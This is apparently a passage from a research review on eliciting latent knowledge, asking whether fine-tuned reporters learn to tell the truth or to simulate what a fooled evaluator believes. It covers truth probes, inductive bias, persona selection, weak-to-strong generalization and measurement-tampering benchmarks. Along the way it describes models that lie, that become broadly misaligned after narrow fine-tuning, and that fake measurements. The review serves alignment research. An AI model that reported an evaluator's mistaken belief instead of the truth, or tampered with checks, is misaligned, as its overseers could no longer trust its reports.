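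Some kinds of training changed the model's representation of truth more. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. This fine-tuning raised the truth scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the new truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original. A developer who specifies a translator before fine-tuning may therefore need to update it afterwards.

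Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may detect how likely or coherent a statement is. Their probe for historical beliefs has a similar weakness, since it might detect outdated science in general without modelling any particular person.

If probes worked this well on the SmartVault's questions, the translator in the worked case would need about 33,000 bits instead of 200 million. A simulator might also need only about that many if the model had already computed the evaluator's conclusion and a probe could read it. A difference of a few hundred bits could then determine which was shorter, and none of these experiments measures the lengths that precisely.

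### Truths that nobody has written down

The truth probes in these experiments were trained on statements that people can check. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't measure success on questions that human experts struggle with, because they would have no correct answers to compare against. But on questions people can answer, "true" and "what a well-informed person would say" have the same labels.

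A probe that appears to be a translator might therefore be simulating a well-informed reader. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* similarly suggests that truth probes probably detect an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, because models learn largely by imitating human text. Sturgeon and colleagues' tests with historical figures don't distinguish a translator from such a simulator, because people today get right the statements those figures would have got wrong. Bob's sums don't either, since any careful person can check them.

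A better test would use something the model knows and people don't. The secret-word model built by Cywiński and colleagues is a small step towards this. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One of their methods, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to earlier layers. Pretraining already supplies that part of the translator, so it takes almost no extra bits. But the researchers knew the secret word, and the model's vocabulary already contained it.

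Newer methods can produce longer answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a decoder to interpret another model's activations. If the decoder is a language model with billions of parameters, its success puts a much weaker upper bound on the translator's length than a linear probe's would. The decoder could also fill gaps in its reading of the activations with what a person would guess.

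Text can supply only the concepts that people write about. A predictor trained on camera footage or protein structures may use concepts that don't appear in text, and these would need extra dictionary entries. In the worked case, if text supplied 99% of the 200-million-bit dictionary, the remaining 1% would still take two million bits, twice as many as the simulator needs.

But new knowledge doesn't always require new concepts. A thief might fool the camera with a physical effect nobody has described, but the owner only needs to know that the diamond is gone. Suppose developers take a model pretrained on text and train it further to predict the SmartVault's footage. If the model tracks the diamond with the same internal variables it uses to process text about burglaries, a probe trained on text might detect the theft. If it learns a separate representation of the room instead, the probe might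 pick up only what the part of the model learned from text infers from the footage. When the evaluator couldn't detect the theft, that part could wrongly infer, as the evaluator would, that the diamond is still there.

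## Does fine-tuning pick the cheapest solution?

A reporter's complexity predicts what training will produce only if training favours simple solutions. A developer can force this with a penalty, but ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't penalise description length. Without such a penalty, if two reporters both reach zero loss, which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, the starting weights and the path gradient descent takes.

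### Three meanings of "cheapest"

The cheapest reporter could be the one with the shortest description, counting everything it needs to compute its answers. It could also be the one that requires the smallest change to the pretrained weights, or the one that gradient descent reaches most easily. A small example with invented numbers shows that these can be different reporters.

Suppose the predictor's activations contain two numbers. One is *t*, which is +1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it isn't. The other is 3*h*, where *h* is +1 if the evaluator would conclude that the diamond is there and −1 otherwise. The reporter gives each number a weight and answers "Yes" if the sum is positive:

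output = *a* · *t* + *b* · 3*h*.

Both weights start at zero, and training pushes the output towards +1 for "Yes" labels and −1 for "No" labels. Since *t* and *h* are equal in every training case, any weights with *a* + 3*b* = 1 fit perfectly. The direct translator has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the human simulator has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/3, and many mixtures of the two also fit.

The translator is at a distance of 1 from the starting weights, and the simulator is at 0.333. The closest solution, at 0.316, is a mixture with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. Gradient descent finds this mixture because every step changes *b* three times as much as *a*. Its output is 0.1*t* + 0.9*h*. In the undetectable theft, *t* is −1 and *h* is +1, so the output is +0.8 and the reporter answers "Yes".

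The translator could still have the shortest description. In the earlier example, it took 200 million bits, while a simulator that had to include its own human model took about a billion. Making *h* three times as large in the activations doesn't change either figure. If the pretrained weights aren't counted, each pure reporter needs only one non-zero weight and the mixture needs two, so the mixture isn't the shortest by that measure either.

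In this example, gradient descent makes the smallest possible change to the weights, but it doesn't always do that. Suppose the evaluator's conclusion reaches the output only through two weights in succession, *u* and *v*:

output = *a* · *t* + 4*uv* · *h*.

Suppose *a* starts at 0 again, and *u* and *v* start at 0.001. The pure simulator, at *u* = *v* = 0.5, is 0.71 away from this starting point, and the translator is still 1 away. The closest solution takes 75% of its output from *h*, but gradient descent with small steps finds one that takes about 99% from *t*. How fast *u* grows depends on the size of *v*, and vice versa, so both grow slowly at first. By the time they would speed up, *a* has already removed nearly all the error. The reporter that gradient descent finds answers "No" in the undetectable theft.

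| Meaning of "cheapest" | One weight for *h* | Two weights for *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest description overall | Translator | Translator |
| Smallest change to the weights | 90% simulator | 75% simulator |
| What gradient descent reaches | 90% simulator | 99% translator |

Swapping *t* and *h* in the network would reverse the last two rows, so a count of bits doesn't predict the outcome of training without an argument about how training works.

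Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out such an argument exactly for *diagonal linear networks*, in which each feature's effect on the output is a product of two weights, as with *u* and *v*. Among all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, gradient descent finds the one with the lowest total penalty, with one term for each feature. If *z* is the feature's effect after fine-tuning and *z* is small, the term is roughly *z*²/(2√*k*), where

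√*k* = 2*c*(1 + *r*)(1 + √(1 + (*β*/*c*)²)) + *γ*².

Here *β* is the feature's effect after pretraining, *c* is the overall size of the weights at the start of pretraining, *r* is the difference in size between the two layers at that time, and *γ* is the size of the output weights at the start of fine-tuning. A larger *k* makes a feature easier to use.

If *r* and *γ* are zero and *c* is 0.01, √*k* is 2.02 for a feature with *β* = 1 and 0.04 for one that pretraining didn't use. The penalty for a small effect is then about a fiftieth as large through the pretrained feature. If *c* is 10, the two values are 40.1 and 40, so the penalties are almost equal. The advantage of using a pretrained feature therefore depends on the weights that the developers started with.

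For larger effects, the penalty grows nearly in proportion to *z* rather than *z*², which favours concentrating on a few features. A network in that regime would be more likely to become a nearly pure translator or simulator than a blend of the two. Anguita and colleagues found that starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers lets a network both reuse pretrained features and refine them. The same starting conditions also affected image classifiers and small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, but these are very different from a fine-tuned language model.

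### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Some of the clearest evidence that training favors solutions with short descriptions comes from networks trained from scratch. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn a rule from seven yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output. The researchers trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ rules, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, fit the training half perfectly and differ only on the test half.

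They first gave networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule each network computed. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the rule's complexity, estimated by how far its list of 128 outputs can be compressed. The number of rules grows roughly as 2^K, so the total probability at each level of complexity stays about the same, and complicated rules don't outweigh simple ones despite being more numerous. They then trained the networks with a form of gradient descent, and the networks did well on the half of the outputs held out for testing if the true rule was simple.

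This result is a problem for arguments that only count solutions. A learner that chose at random among all the rules that fit the training half would do no better than chance on the test half, but the trained networks did much better. Many different bad reporters fit ELK's labels, but their number makes training likely to find one only if each also has a reasonable probability of its own.

The experiment also shows that a network can be strongly biased toward simple solutions and still not find them. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule, but the trained networks typically found rules more complicated than the true one, and they did worse on simple targets. With the narrower distribution, the rule that training found most often was typically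 simpler than the true one. A reporter trained this way might be simpler than both the translator and the simulator. For instance, it might only check for a bright shape on the pedestal.

K also differs from the quantity in Christiano's comparison, where a 9,000-bit difference between two policies made one of them 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. Mingard and colleagues used K to measure how compressible a rule's outputs are, while Christiano compared the lengths of the programs needed to compute them. Both reporters answer "Yes" or "No" and agree on nearly every case, so their lists of answers could be almost equally compressible even if one of them needs a billion-bit model of people. Fine-tuning also starts from pretrained weights, and the probabilities of different functions may be very different under those than under random weights.

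The preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), accepts that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own. It says that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

### How small a change is enough

For pretrained models, there is a way to measure how little has to change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned early language models while allowing them to move in only a few directions. They write the new weights as

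*θ* = *θ*₀ + P(*δ*),

where *θ*₀ is the pretrained weights, *δ* is a short list of *d* numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads those numbers over all the weights. Training adjusts only *δ*. The smallest *d* that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning is the task's *intrinsic dimension*.

RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and 774 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as the task's description length given the pretrained model, which is close to the conditional description length used above. Storing the 207 numbers at 32 bits each takes 6,624 bits, plus a seed to regenerate the random map.

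They also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. It kept falling, although pretraining never used the tasks' training sets. Among a range of other models, larger ones generally had lower intrinsic dimension. Pretraining on text therefore makes it possible to learn many language tasks by tuning few free parameters, including tasks that nobody considered when choosing the text.

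Intrinsic dimension is measured for a task, though, and ELK has one task with two solutions. If a reporter's training set had an intrinsic dimension of 300, training 300 parameters could produce at least one good solution, but it could be the translator, the simulator, or something that is right only 90% as often. Measuring each reporter's dimension separately would require labels for cases where the truth and the evaluator's conclusion differ.

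Aghajanyan and colleagues forced the change to be small, while ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight, so the existence of a small change doesn't mean that ordinary fine-tuning makes one. Their results do make the argument from conditional description length more realistic, because gradient descent found these short solutions in practice.

### Which feature fine-tuning uses

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested more directly which of two features a model uses when both predict the labels. They expected the choice to depend on how *extractable* each feature is, meaning how easily a classifier can learn to detect it from the pretrained representation.

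They measured extractability as the number of bits needed to send someone a list of labels in blocks. A model trained on the blocks already sent predicts the next block, and the sender transmits only enough to correct the predictions. If the feature is easy to learn, the predictions soon become accurate and the total number of bits is small. Training the classifier can change all of the model's weights, so the measure depends partly on how fast gradient descent learns the feature. This makes it the closest of these measurements to the third row of the table above.

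In one set of tests, Lovering and colleagues trained a small network, without pretraining, to classify sequences of ten numbers. A target feature determined the label, and at first another feature, the presence of the number 2, always occurred with it. They then replaced some examples with ones that contained a 2 but not the target feature, and checked how many it took before the network stopped relying on the 2.

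Detecting the 2 took about 370 bits. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which took 290 bits, the network learned to ignore the 2 even with only 0.1% of the examples contradicting it. When the target feature was whether the first number equals the last, which took about 398,000 bits, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained language models on 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The target was a grammar rule, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. The competing feature was something like sentence length or the presence of a negative word. The more extractable the rule was relative to its competitor, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it followed the rule. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, where −1 is a perfect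 inverse relationship.

The result most relevant to ELK comes from the datasets without counterexamples, in which the rule and its competitor always occurred together. Models still followed the rule if it was the easier of the two to extract. ELK's training set has the same form, with "the diamond is there" and "the evaluator would conclude that it is there" as the two features. Counterexamples would be undetectable thefts labeled "No", which nobody can supply. If the pattern holds, a fine-tuned reporter will use whichever feature is easier to extract, and no realistic number of easy cases will change that.

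The evidence is mixed on whether the truth or a person's belief is easier to extract from a model. In Zhu and colleagues' stories, far more of Mistral-7B's attention heads encoded the truth than encoded a character's belief, which favours the translator on simple facts. But larger models seem to represent beliefs better, and nobody has compared how easily truth and belief can be extracted on questions that evaluators get wrong because the evidence is misleading.

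Lovering and colleagues don't claim to have shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. One could test this by changing how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning and seeing whether that changes which feature the model uses. The features they studied were also much simpler than an evaluator's conclusion, which may depend on a long chain of inference.

A model that already represents a feature may still not use it after fine-tuning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on data in which a surface feature and a linguistic feature predicted the labels equally well. Control experiments had first checked that the models could learn each feature alone. The paper concluded that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the linguistic feature, but only with abundant data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable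 Features* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs and is used to build AI assistants, favors features that are easier to extract.

Lovering and colleagues' measure counts the bits needed to describe the labels, not the length of a reporter. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) comes closer to measuring the reporter by subtracting the bits needed to send the same labels with the fine-tuned model. The difference is the predictive information that the weights absorbed from the data. This is meant to distinguish fine-tuning that *elicits* what a model could already do from fine-tuning that *teaches* it something new. A reporter that absorbed very little would have to rely mostly on what pretraining supplied, but that could be either a representation of the truth or a model of people.

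### Starting from a writer

Another reason to expect simulation is simpler and doesn't depend on these measurements. A base model already continues text as a human writer would. Given a description of the footage and asked whether the diamond is safe, it predicts what a person would write next, and on the easy cases that prediction matches the labels. Fine-tuning then has almost no error to correct, so it leaves the model nearly unchanged and still simulating people.

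But people write with different amounts of knowledge about what happened. Some describe what they saw on a screen, while others investigated the theft, or committed it and later confessed. A novel's narrator may know things that no character knows. The base model can continue text written from any of these perspectives, and on the easy cases a well-informed, truthful writer gives the same answers as someone who only watched the footage.

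*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, develops this picture into a general account of how AI assistants work. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each example in the later training is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that question.

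In the strictest version, which they describe and consider somewhat too strong, fine-tuning amounts to updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. For an informed writer I and a viewer V who knows only the footage, the odds after training on labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ would be

P(I | *y*) / P(V | *y*) = [P(I) / P(V)] × ∏ᵢ P(*y*ᵢ | I) / P(*y*ᵢ | V).

On the easy cases, the viewer and the informed writer agree on the probability of every label, so every factor in the product is 1 and the labels don't change the odds. If the viewer was nine times as probable as the informed writer before training, it is still nine times as probable after a million cases. The choice between them therefore depends on the starting odds, which the prompt can change. A question at the end of a camera log makes the viewer more probable, while the same question in an investigator's final report makes the informed writer more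 probable.

This strengthens the reply to the starting-point argument but doesn't make the informed writer a direct translator. A direct translator would have to fill in the writer's knowledge from the predictor's own inferences, including ones no writer has ever been in a position to make. Investigators in the training text know only what investigators can find out, so a model that continues as one may only produce the best conclusion a person could reach, which is what ARC's thorough simulator does.

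Marks and colleagues' main evidence from training is emergent misalignment. For example, models fine-tuned only to write insecure code have expressed a desire to harm people. At least two solutions fit such data. A model could learn just to write insecure code when asked for code, or it could learn to adopt the character of a person who would do that, including that person's other traits. The models moved towards the second, more general solution, although nothing in the data required it.

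Fine-tuning may produce the general solution because that solution only has to make an existing character more probable everywhere, while the narrow solution also has to restrict the change to requests for code. If this is right, fine-tuning favours a small adjustment to something pretraining supplied over a more exact rule that fits equally well. That would support using conditional description length to compare reporters. It wouldn't favour the simulator in particular, because the honest, well-informed writer is also a character that pretraining supplied.

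The result of fine-tuning also depends on what the examples imply about their writer. In *inoculation prompting*, researchers train on the same insecure code but change the prompts so that the user asks for it, and the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear. The code is no longer evidence of malice, since a helpful programmer would also write it on request. Similarly, Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to deny knowing its instructions, when it could decline to reveal them, selects a persona more willing to lie. A false label in a reporter's training set could point to an honest person who was fooled or to an informed one who is lying. Only a reporter that imitates the fooled person is a human simulator in ARC's sense, but neither kind of reporter would reveal the theft.

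Studies of models' internals also suggest that fine-tuning reuses features learned in pretraining. In GPT-4o, one feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction in activation space that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, and this direction already exists after pretraining alone. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to the way evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for many purposes. However, they warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

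Some results fit the account less well. In one study, small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip, where heads would lead to a harmless probability problem and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The continuation was part of the user's message, so the later training had changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's own lines, which a simple choice among characters wouldn't do.

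Marks and colleagues expect reuse to explain less as developers do more training after pretraining. It might also explain less when a task is hard to fit by adapting a persona, as with models that process industrial sensor data. The SmartVault's predictor is closer to those models than to a chat assistant. A reporter for it would have to connect camera footage and actuator commands to what it learned from pretraining on text. If that connection is complicated enough, fine-tuning would have to learn a lot to produce either kind of reporter.

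## What do models trained on imperfect labels learn when the two solutions come apart?

The direct translator and the human simulator fit flawless labels equally well, but people make mistakes. When a model of the evaluator can predict a mistake, only the simulator matches the label. If this happens often enough, training can favour the simulator even where it is more complex or takes more computation.

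Researchers who know which labels are wrong can also check whether a trained model copies the mistakes or corrects them. In several of these experiments, the labels come from a smaller model or an automatic check. Pretraining on human text does not give a model a ready-made account of either source, so a model that corrects their mistakes might still copy a person's mistakes.

### How many mistakes can the translator afford?

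Unpredictable labeling mistakes do little harm because they penalize both reporters equally. If the evaluator mislabels one example in a thousand by accident, neither reporter can predict which one. But if the evaluator always mistakes a reflection in the glass for the diamond, the simulator can learn to make the same mistake, and training penalizes the translator on every such label.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method that favours the translator on perfect labels will still favour it if the number of mistakes is small enough to fall within a "margin of error". Suppose a learner counts a bit of loss the same as a bit of description, the simulator predicts all 10,000 labels exactly, including the mistaken ones, and the translator gives each of its answers a probability of 99.9%. Each mistaken label then adds about 10 bits to the translator's loss, and the correct labels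 add about 14 bits in total. The translator's loss is therefore about 214 bits with twenty mistakes and about 413 with forty. If the translator's description is 300 bits shorter than the simulator's, the learner would prefer the translator at twenty mistakes but switch to the simulator by forty, which is only 0.4% of the labels.

In the earlier worked case, the translator was about 800 million bits shorter than a simulator that had to supply its own human model. No number of mistakes in 10,000 labels could close that gap. A simulator that reused the human model in the weights was shorter than the translator, and correcting every label would not have changed that. Christiano and colleagues likewise considered inductive bias a more fundamental obstacle than label mistakes, which they saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate.

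One approach is to penalise an answer only if the evaluator finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative. An honest answer should almost never lose such a comparison, but probabilities are harder to grade this way. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying and it stayed, 90% would have been a better answer, but 10% wasn't plainly wrong. Christiano and colleagues propose having the reporter answer "Yes" or "No" about one sampled future at a time, then estimating the probability from many samples.

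Another idea is to train an AI critic to point out how the evaluator might be wrong. If the criticism leaves the evaluator unsure, the case gets no label, which is fine as long as enough confident cases remain. Christiano and colleagues expect finding these errors to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and the evaluator's judgement. The critic can help only with mistakes that a person recognises once somebody explains them.

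Some projects might need a billion labels without a single error. Christiano and colleagues think people could label any one example that reliably, but that doing so for all of them might cost too much. Instead, developers could look for the few labels that lead training to produce the simulator. They would take questions on which the two reporters disagree and use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a given answer. Mistaken labels that had changed the outcome should stand out, and developers could discard them or relabel them more carefully. This also relies on training already favouring the translator. If training favours the simulator, it will still produce the simulator after the influential mistakes are removed.

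Learning from fewer labels would also let developers tolerate a higher rate of label errors. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the translator, they can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But the method for reducing the number of labels must not favour the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues warn against a reporter that learns quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor. Fine-tuning a pretrained model raises the same concern, because it reduces the number of labels people have to get right but also gives the simulator a human model.

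### Asking about French

Before the ELK report, Christiano proposed a test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). It starts with a model that has learned to predict both English and French text from data with few translations. To predict French well, the model has to use grammar, the meanings of words and the writer's tone. Suppose its developers can check grammar in a textbook and meanings in a dictionary but cannot check tone. They fine-tune the model to answer questions in English about the grammar and meanings, then ask it about tone. In the experiment, unlike in the real problem, bilingual speakers can grade the answers about tone.

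Tone might be harder than grammar, so Christiano suggested testing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one not. He also wanted only three to five categories, because going from questions that careful people can answer to questions nobody can answer is a single large jump, and results from a model trained on a thousand similar categories would be poor evidence of how a model handles that jump.

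He expected the plain version to fail and preferred to also train the model to give plausible answers. A person who reads no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. Penalising such replies leaves models that report the tone truthfully and models that make up convincing answers. Since the same model has to be accurate about grammar and meanings, reporting tone truthfully too might be the easiest thing to learn.

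Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at around 50%. In the discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one commenter put the chance of a negative result at more than 80%. The commenter objected that there are many degrees of inaccuracy between full honesty and coherent bluffing, all consistent with the training. The reply was that a model can't stay coherent under every kind of questioning without working out what the words mean to people, and that once it has done this, honesty is much more plausible.

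Christiano's main concern about the test was that pretraining may make honesty the easier solution, because text contains plenty of honest answers to questions about French and hardly any convincing nonsense about it. He expected this help to disappear on tasks that no human knows how to do, and suggested repeating the test with a model that plays StarCraft and has read nothing about the game. The imbalance in the text is also smaller for a human simulator than for a bluffer, because a simulator writes what a sincere but mistaken person would write, and text has plenty of that.

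Christiano thought models like GPT-3 would fail for more ordinary reasons well before they learned to tell people what they want to hear. A success with those models would therefore have been weak evidence of whether later models would do so.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic assembled models that lie, meaning they generate statements they believe to be false, and tried to make them honest. Fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompting for honesty worked best. The fine-tuning result suggests that training for honesty can generalize beyond its training data. But if that data covers only matters people can check, a human simulator would fit it as well as a translator.

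### Small models as supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied training on mistaken labels, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The larger models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining compute varied by seven orders of magnitude from the smallest model to the largest.

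They measure the share of a gap recovered, as in the tests on quirky models. Here the gap runs from the supervisor's accuracy to the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, so a student that copies its supervisor exactly scores 0. In a side experiment, the supervisor, AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. A larger network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 41.5%.

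| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
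| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further pretraining-style training on the conversations |

The confidence reward lets the student's answer differ from a label when the student's own prediction is strong. On the language benchmarks, it helped most with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, raising the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

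Students were usually more accurate than their supervisors, but they also copied some of their mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer, and the rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right. A perfect student would agree with it 70% of the time. If the student gets 80% right and agrees with the supervisor 80% of the time, it must share the supervisor's wrong answer on 15% of the questions, or half of the supervisor's mistakes.

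Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the share recovered on the language tasks and about 5 on the preference task, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, ordinary training would end in perfect imitation of the supervisor.

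*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by deriving bounds on the student's error. The supervisor's quality and the training objective are the main limits on the student, which overfits to the supervisor's labels if it trains too long. For tasks with numerical outputs, the paper also proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree.

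The student represents more than its final answers show. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer with correct labels to measure how readable the truth was. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the base model and 78% after it was fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. So training on partly wrong labels made the truth easier to read, even though the student's answers reproduced some of the mistakes. By this measure, fine-tuning on a flawed evaluator's labels could make the translator easier to learn while training the model to act as a simulator. Someone would still need correct labels to find the right probe.

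### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit them. This seems encouraging for ELK, but Burns and colleagues warn that the result may depend on who made the mistakes. Their students had no earlier training in predicting a small language model's errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may copy human errors much more easily.

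They tested part of this explanation by controlling how easy the mistakes were to predict. They took a mid-sized model's internal representations of a set of science questions and trained linear probes on them to serve as supervisor and student. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor, and the two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right.

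The researchers then made new labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random. Nothing in the questions predicted these mistakes, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor whose mistakes were predictable. The student corrected the random mistakes but repeated the predictable ones, and its accuracy ended close to the supervisor's before the flips.

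This is the most direct evidence here on how the difficulty of simulation affects what a model learns. The first two versions had equally accurate labels and equally available correct answers, and differed only in how hard the mistakes were to predict. A pretrained model of people would make a human evaluator's mistakes easier to predict. How much easier depends on how well that model fits the evaluator, and the tests with Norwegian schoolchildren described earlier suggest that models are still poor at predicting which questions a particular group will get wrong.

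The experiments have a second bias in the same direction. Many of the language tasks resemble pretraining text in which competent people gave the right answers, which Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage". A student that beats its supervisor may therefore be reporting what a competent person would say, which on these tasks is nearly always the truth. The image experiment avoids this because its student was pretrained without labels, and that student still recovered 41.5% of the gap.

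In the preference task, the "correct" labels are human raters' choices, so a good human simulator would be right by definition. If pretraining made simulating raters the obvious solution, a little noisy supervision might have been enough to elicit it, but the students recovered less of the gap here than on almost any other task. Further training to predict the conversations, with the raters' choices removed, raised the share recovered by about 10–20%. Raters' preferences may be noisy and hard to learn, but the low recovery also fits the earlier evidence that a model that can predict what people write can't necessarily predict how they evaluate.

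Burns and colleagues also tested a setup closer to ELK's baseline, in which the labels are correct but cover only easy cases. They fine-tuned models on chess puzzles that human players find easy and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. They may have learned to predict the moves of ordinary players, but learning habits that suit easy positions would produce the same pattern. In a preliminary test on language tasks, with difficulty rated by GPT-4, training on easier examples generalised well to harder ones.

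Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise a strong model to check whether small models are a fair stand-in for human supervisors. The children would make human mistakes, and adults would know the right answers. The test would also show whether larger student models still copy their supervisors' mistakes less when people commonly make those mistakes.

### Preferring what a person would write

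In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which pretraining does supply the alternative. They trained *reward models*, which judge which of two responses is better, to pick the response that follows an instruction. The labels were mostly right; a student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. The researchers then tested the models on 69 changes of subject or situation, including some where following an instruction differs from behaving like people in internet text.

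The models generalised well when only the subject changed. LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned to judge answers to Python programming problems, judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy. It did much worse when the two rules gave different results. After training on ordinary instructions, it often preferred a response that broke an instruction if the prompt offered the responder $100 to do so. It also favoured responses that contained common misconceptions or typical human reasoning errors.

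Clymer and colleagues compared these choices with a rule that needs no fine-tuning and picks whichever response is more probable under the base model. The fine-tuned model's judgments of instruction-following matched this rule slightly more often than they matched the correct labels (70% versus 66% of the test examples).

Something in the training examples must have led the reward model to prefer probable responses. The preference isn't simply left over from learning to continue text, because a reward model gets a new final layer with random weights, and swapping the "good" and "bad" labels would have reversed its preferences. One possible explanation is that good responses in the training sets were usually also the more probable ones, so the model could use probability as a shortcut. But the strength of this link in a training set only weakly predicted how far the model later made the same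 mistakes as the rule (*r* = 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead, on evidence they consider weak, that pretraining makes some features more noticeable, such as whether a response sounds like a helpful or agreeable person, and that the model learns to rely on those features during fine-tuning.

Larger models still had the problem. From 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, the models improved on tests where only the subject changed, but on average they didn't improve on the tests that separated the two rules, and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the probability rule. Burns and colleagues had found that larger student models copied small models' mistakes less. Both results could be explained if larger models are better at whatever pretraining trains them to do, which includes reproducing human mistakes but not those of small networks. The two experiments differ in too many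 other ways to confirm this explanation, and LLaMA-30B is far less capable than current models.

The reward models also seem to have imitated a person writing a response more than a person evaluating one. Someone who sees an offer of $100 may well take it, but a person grading that response would notice that it broke the instruction. An ELK human simulator would give the grader's answer. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning picked up something human-like that the labels didn't require, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning picks up the evaluator's beliefs.

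### Faking the measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) turned the SmartVault into datasets for language models, with labels from automatic measurements instead of an evaluator. In one dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program and the diamond is an object in it. Code written for a "protector" and a "robber" changes the list, and three print statements then check the vault for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and something named "Diamond". The robber can take the diamond and still leave all three checks positive, for instance if a hard rock remains in the vault and other code has overwritten the other two checks.

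Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted part, in which they may not. The true labels for the untrusted part are unavailable during training. Each detector's score is its AUROC at distinguishing real successes from faked ones.

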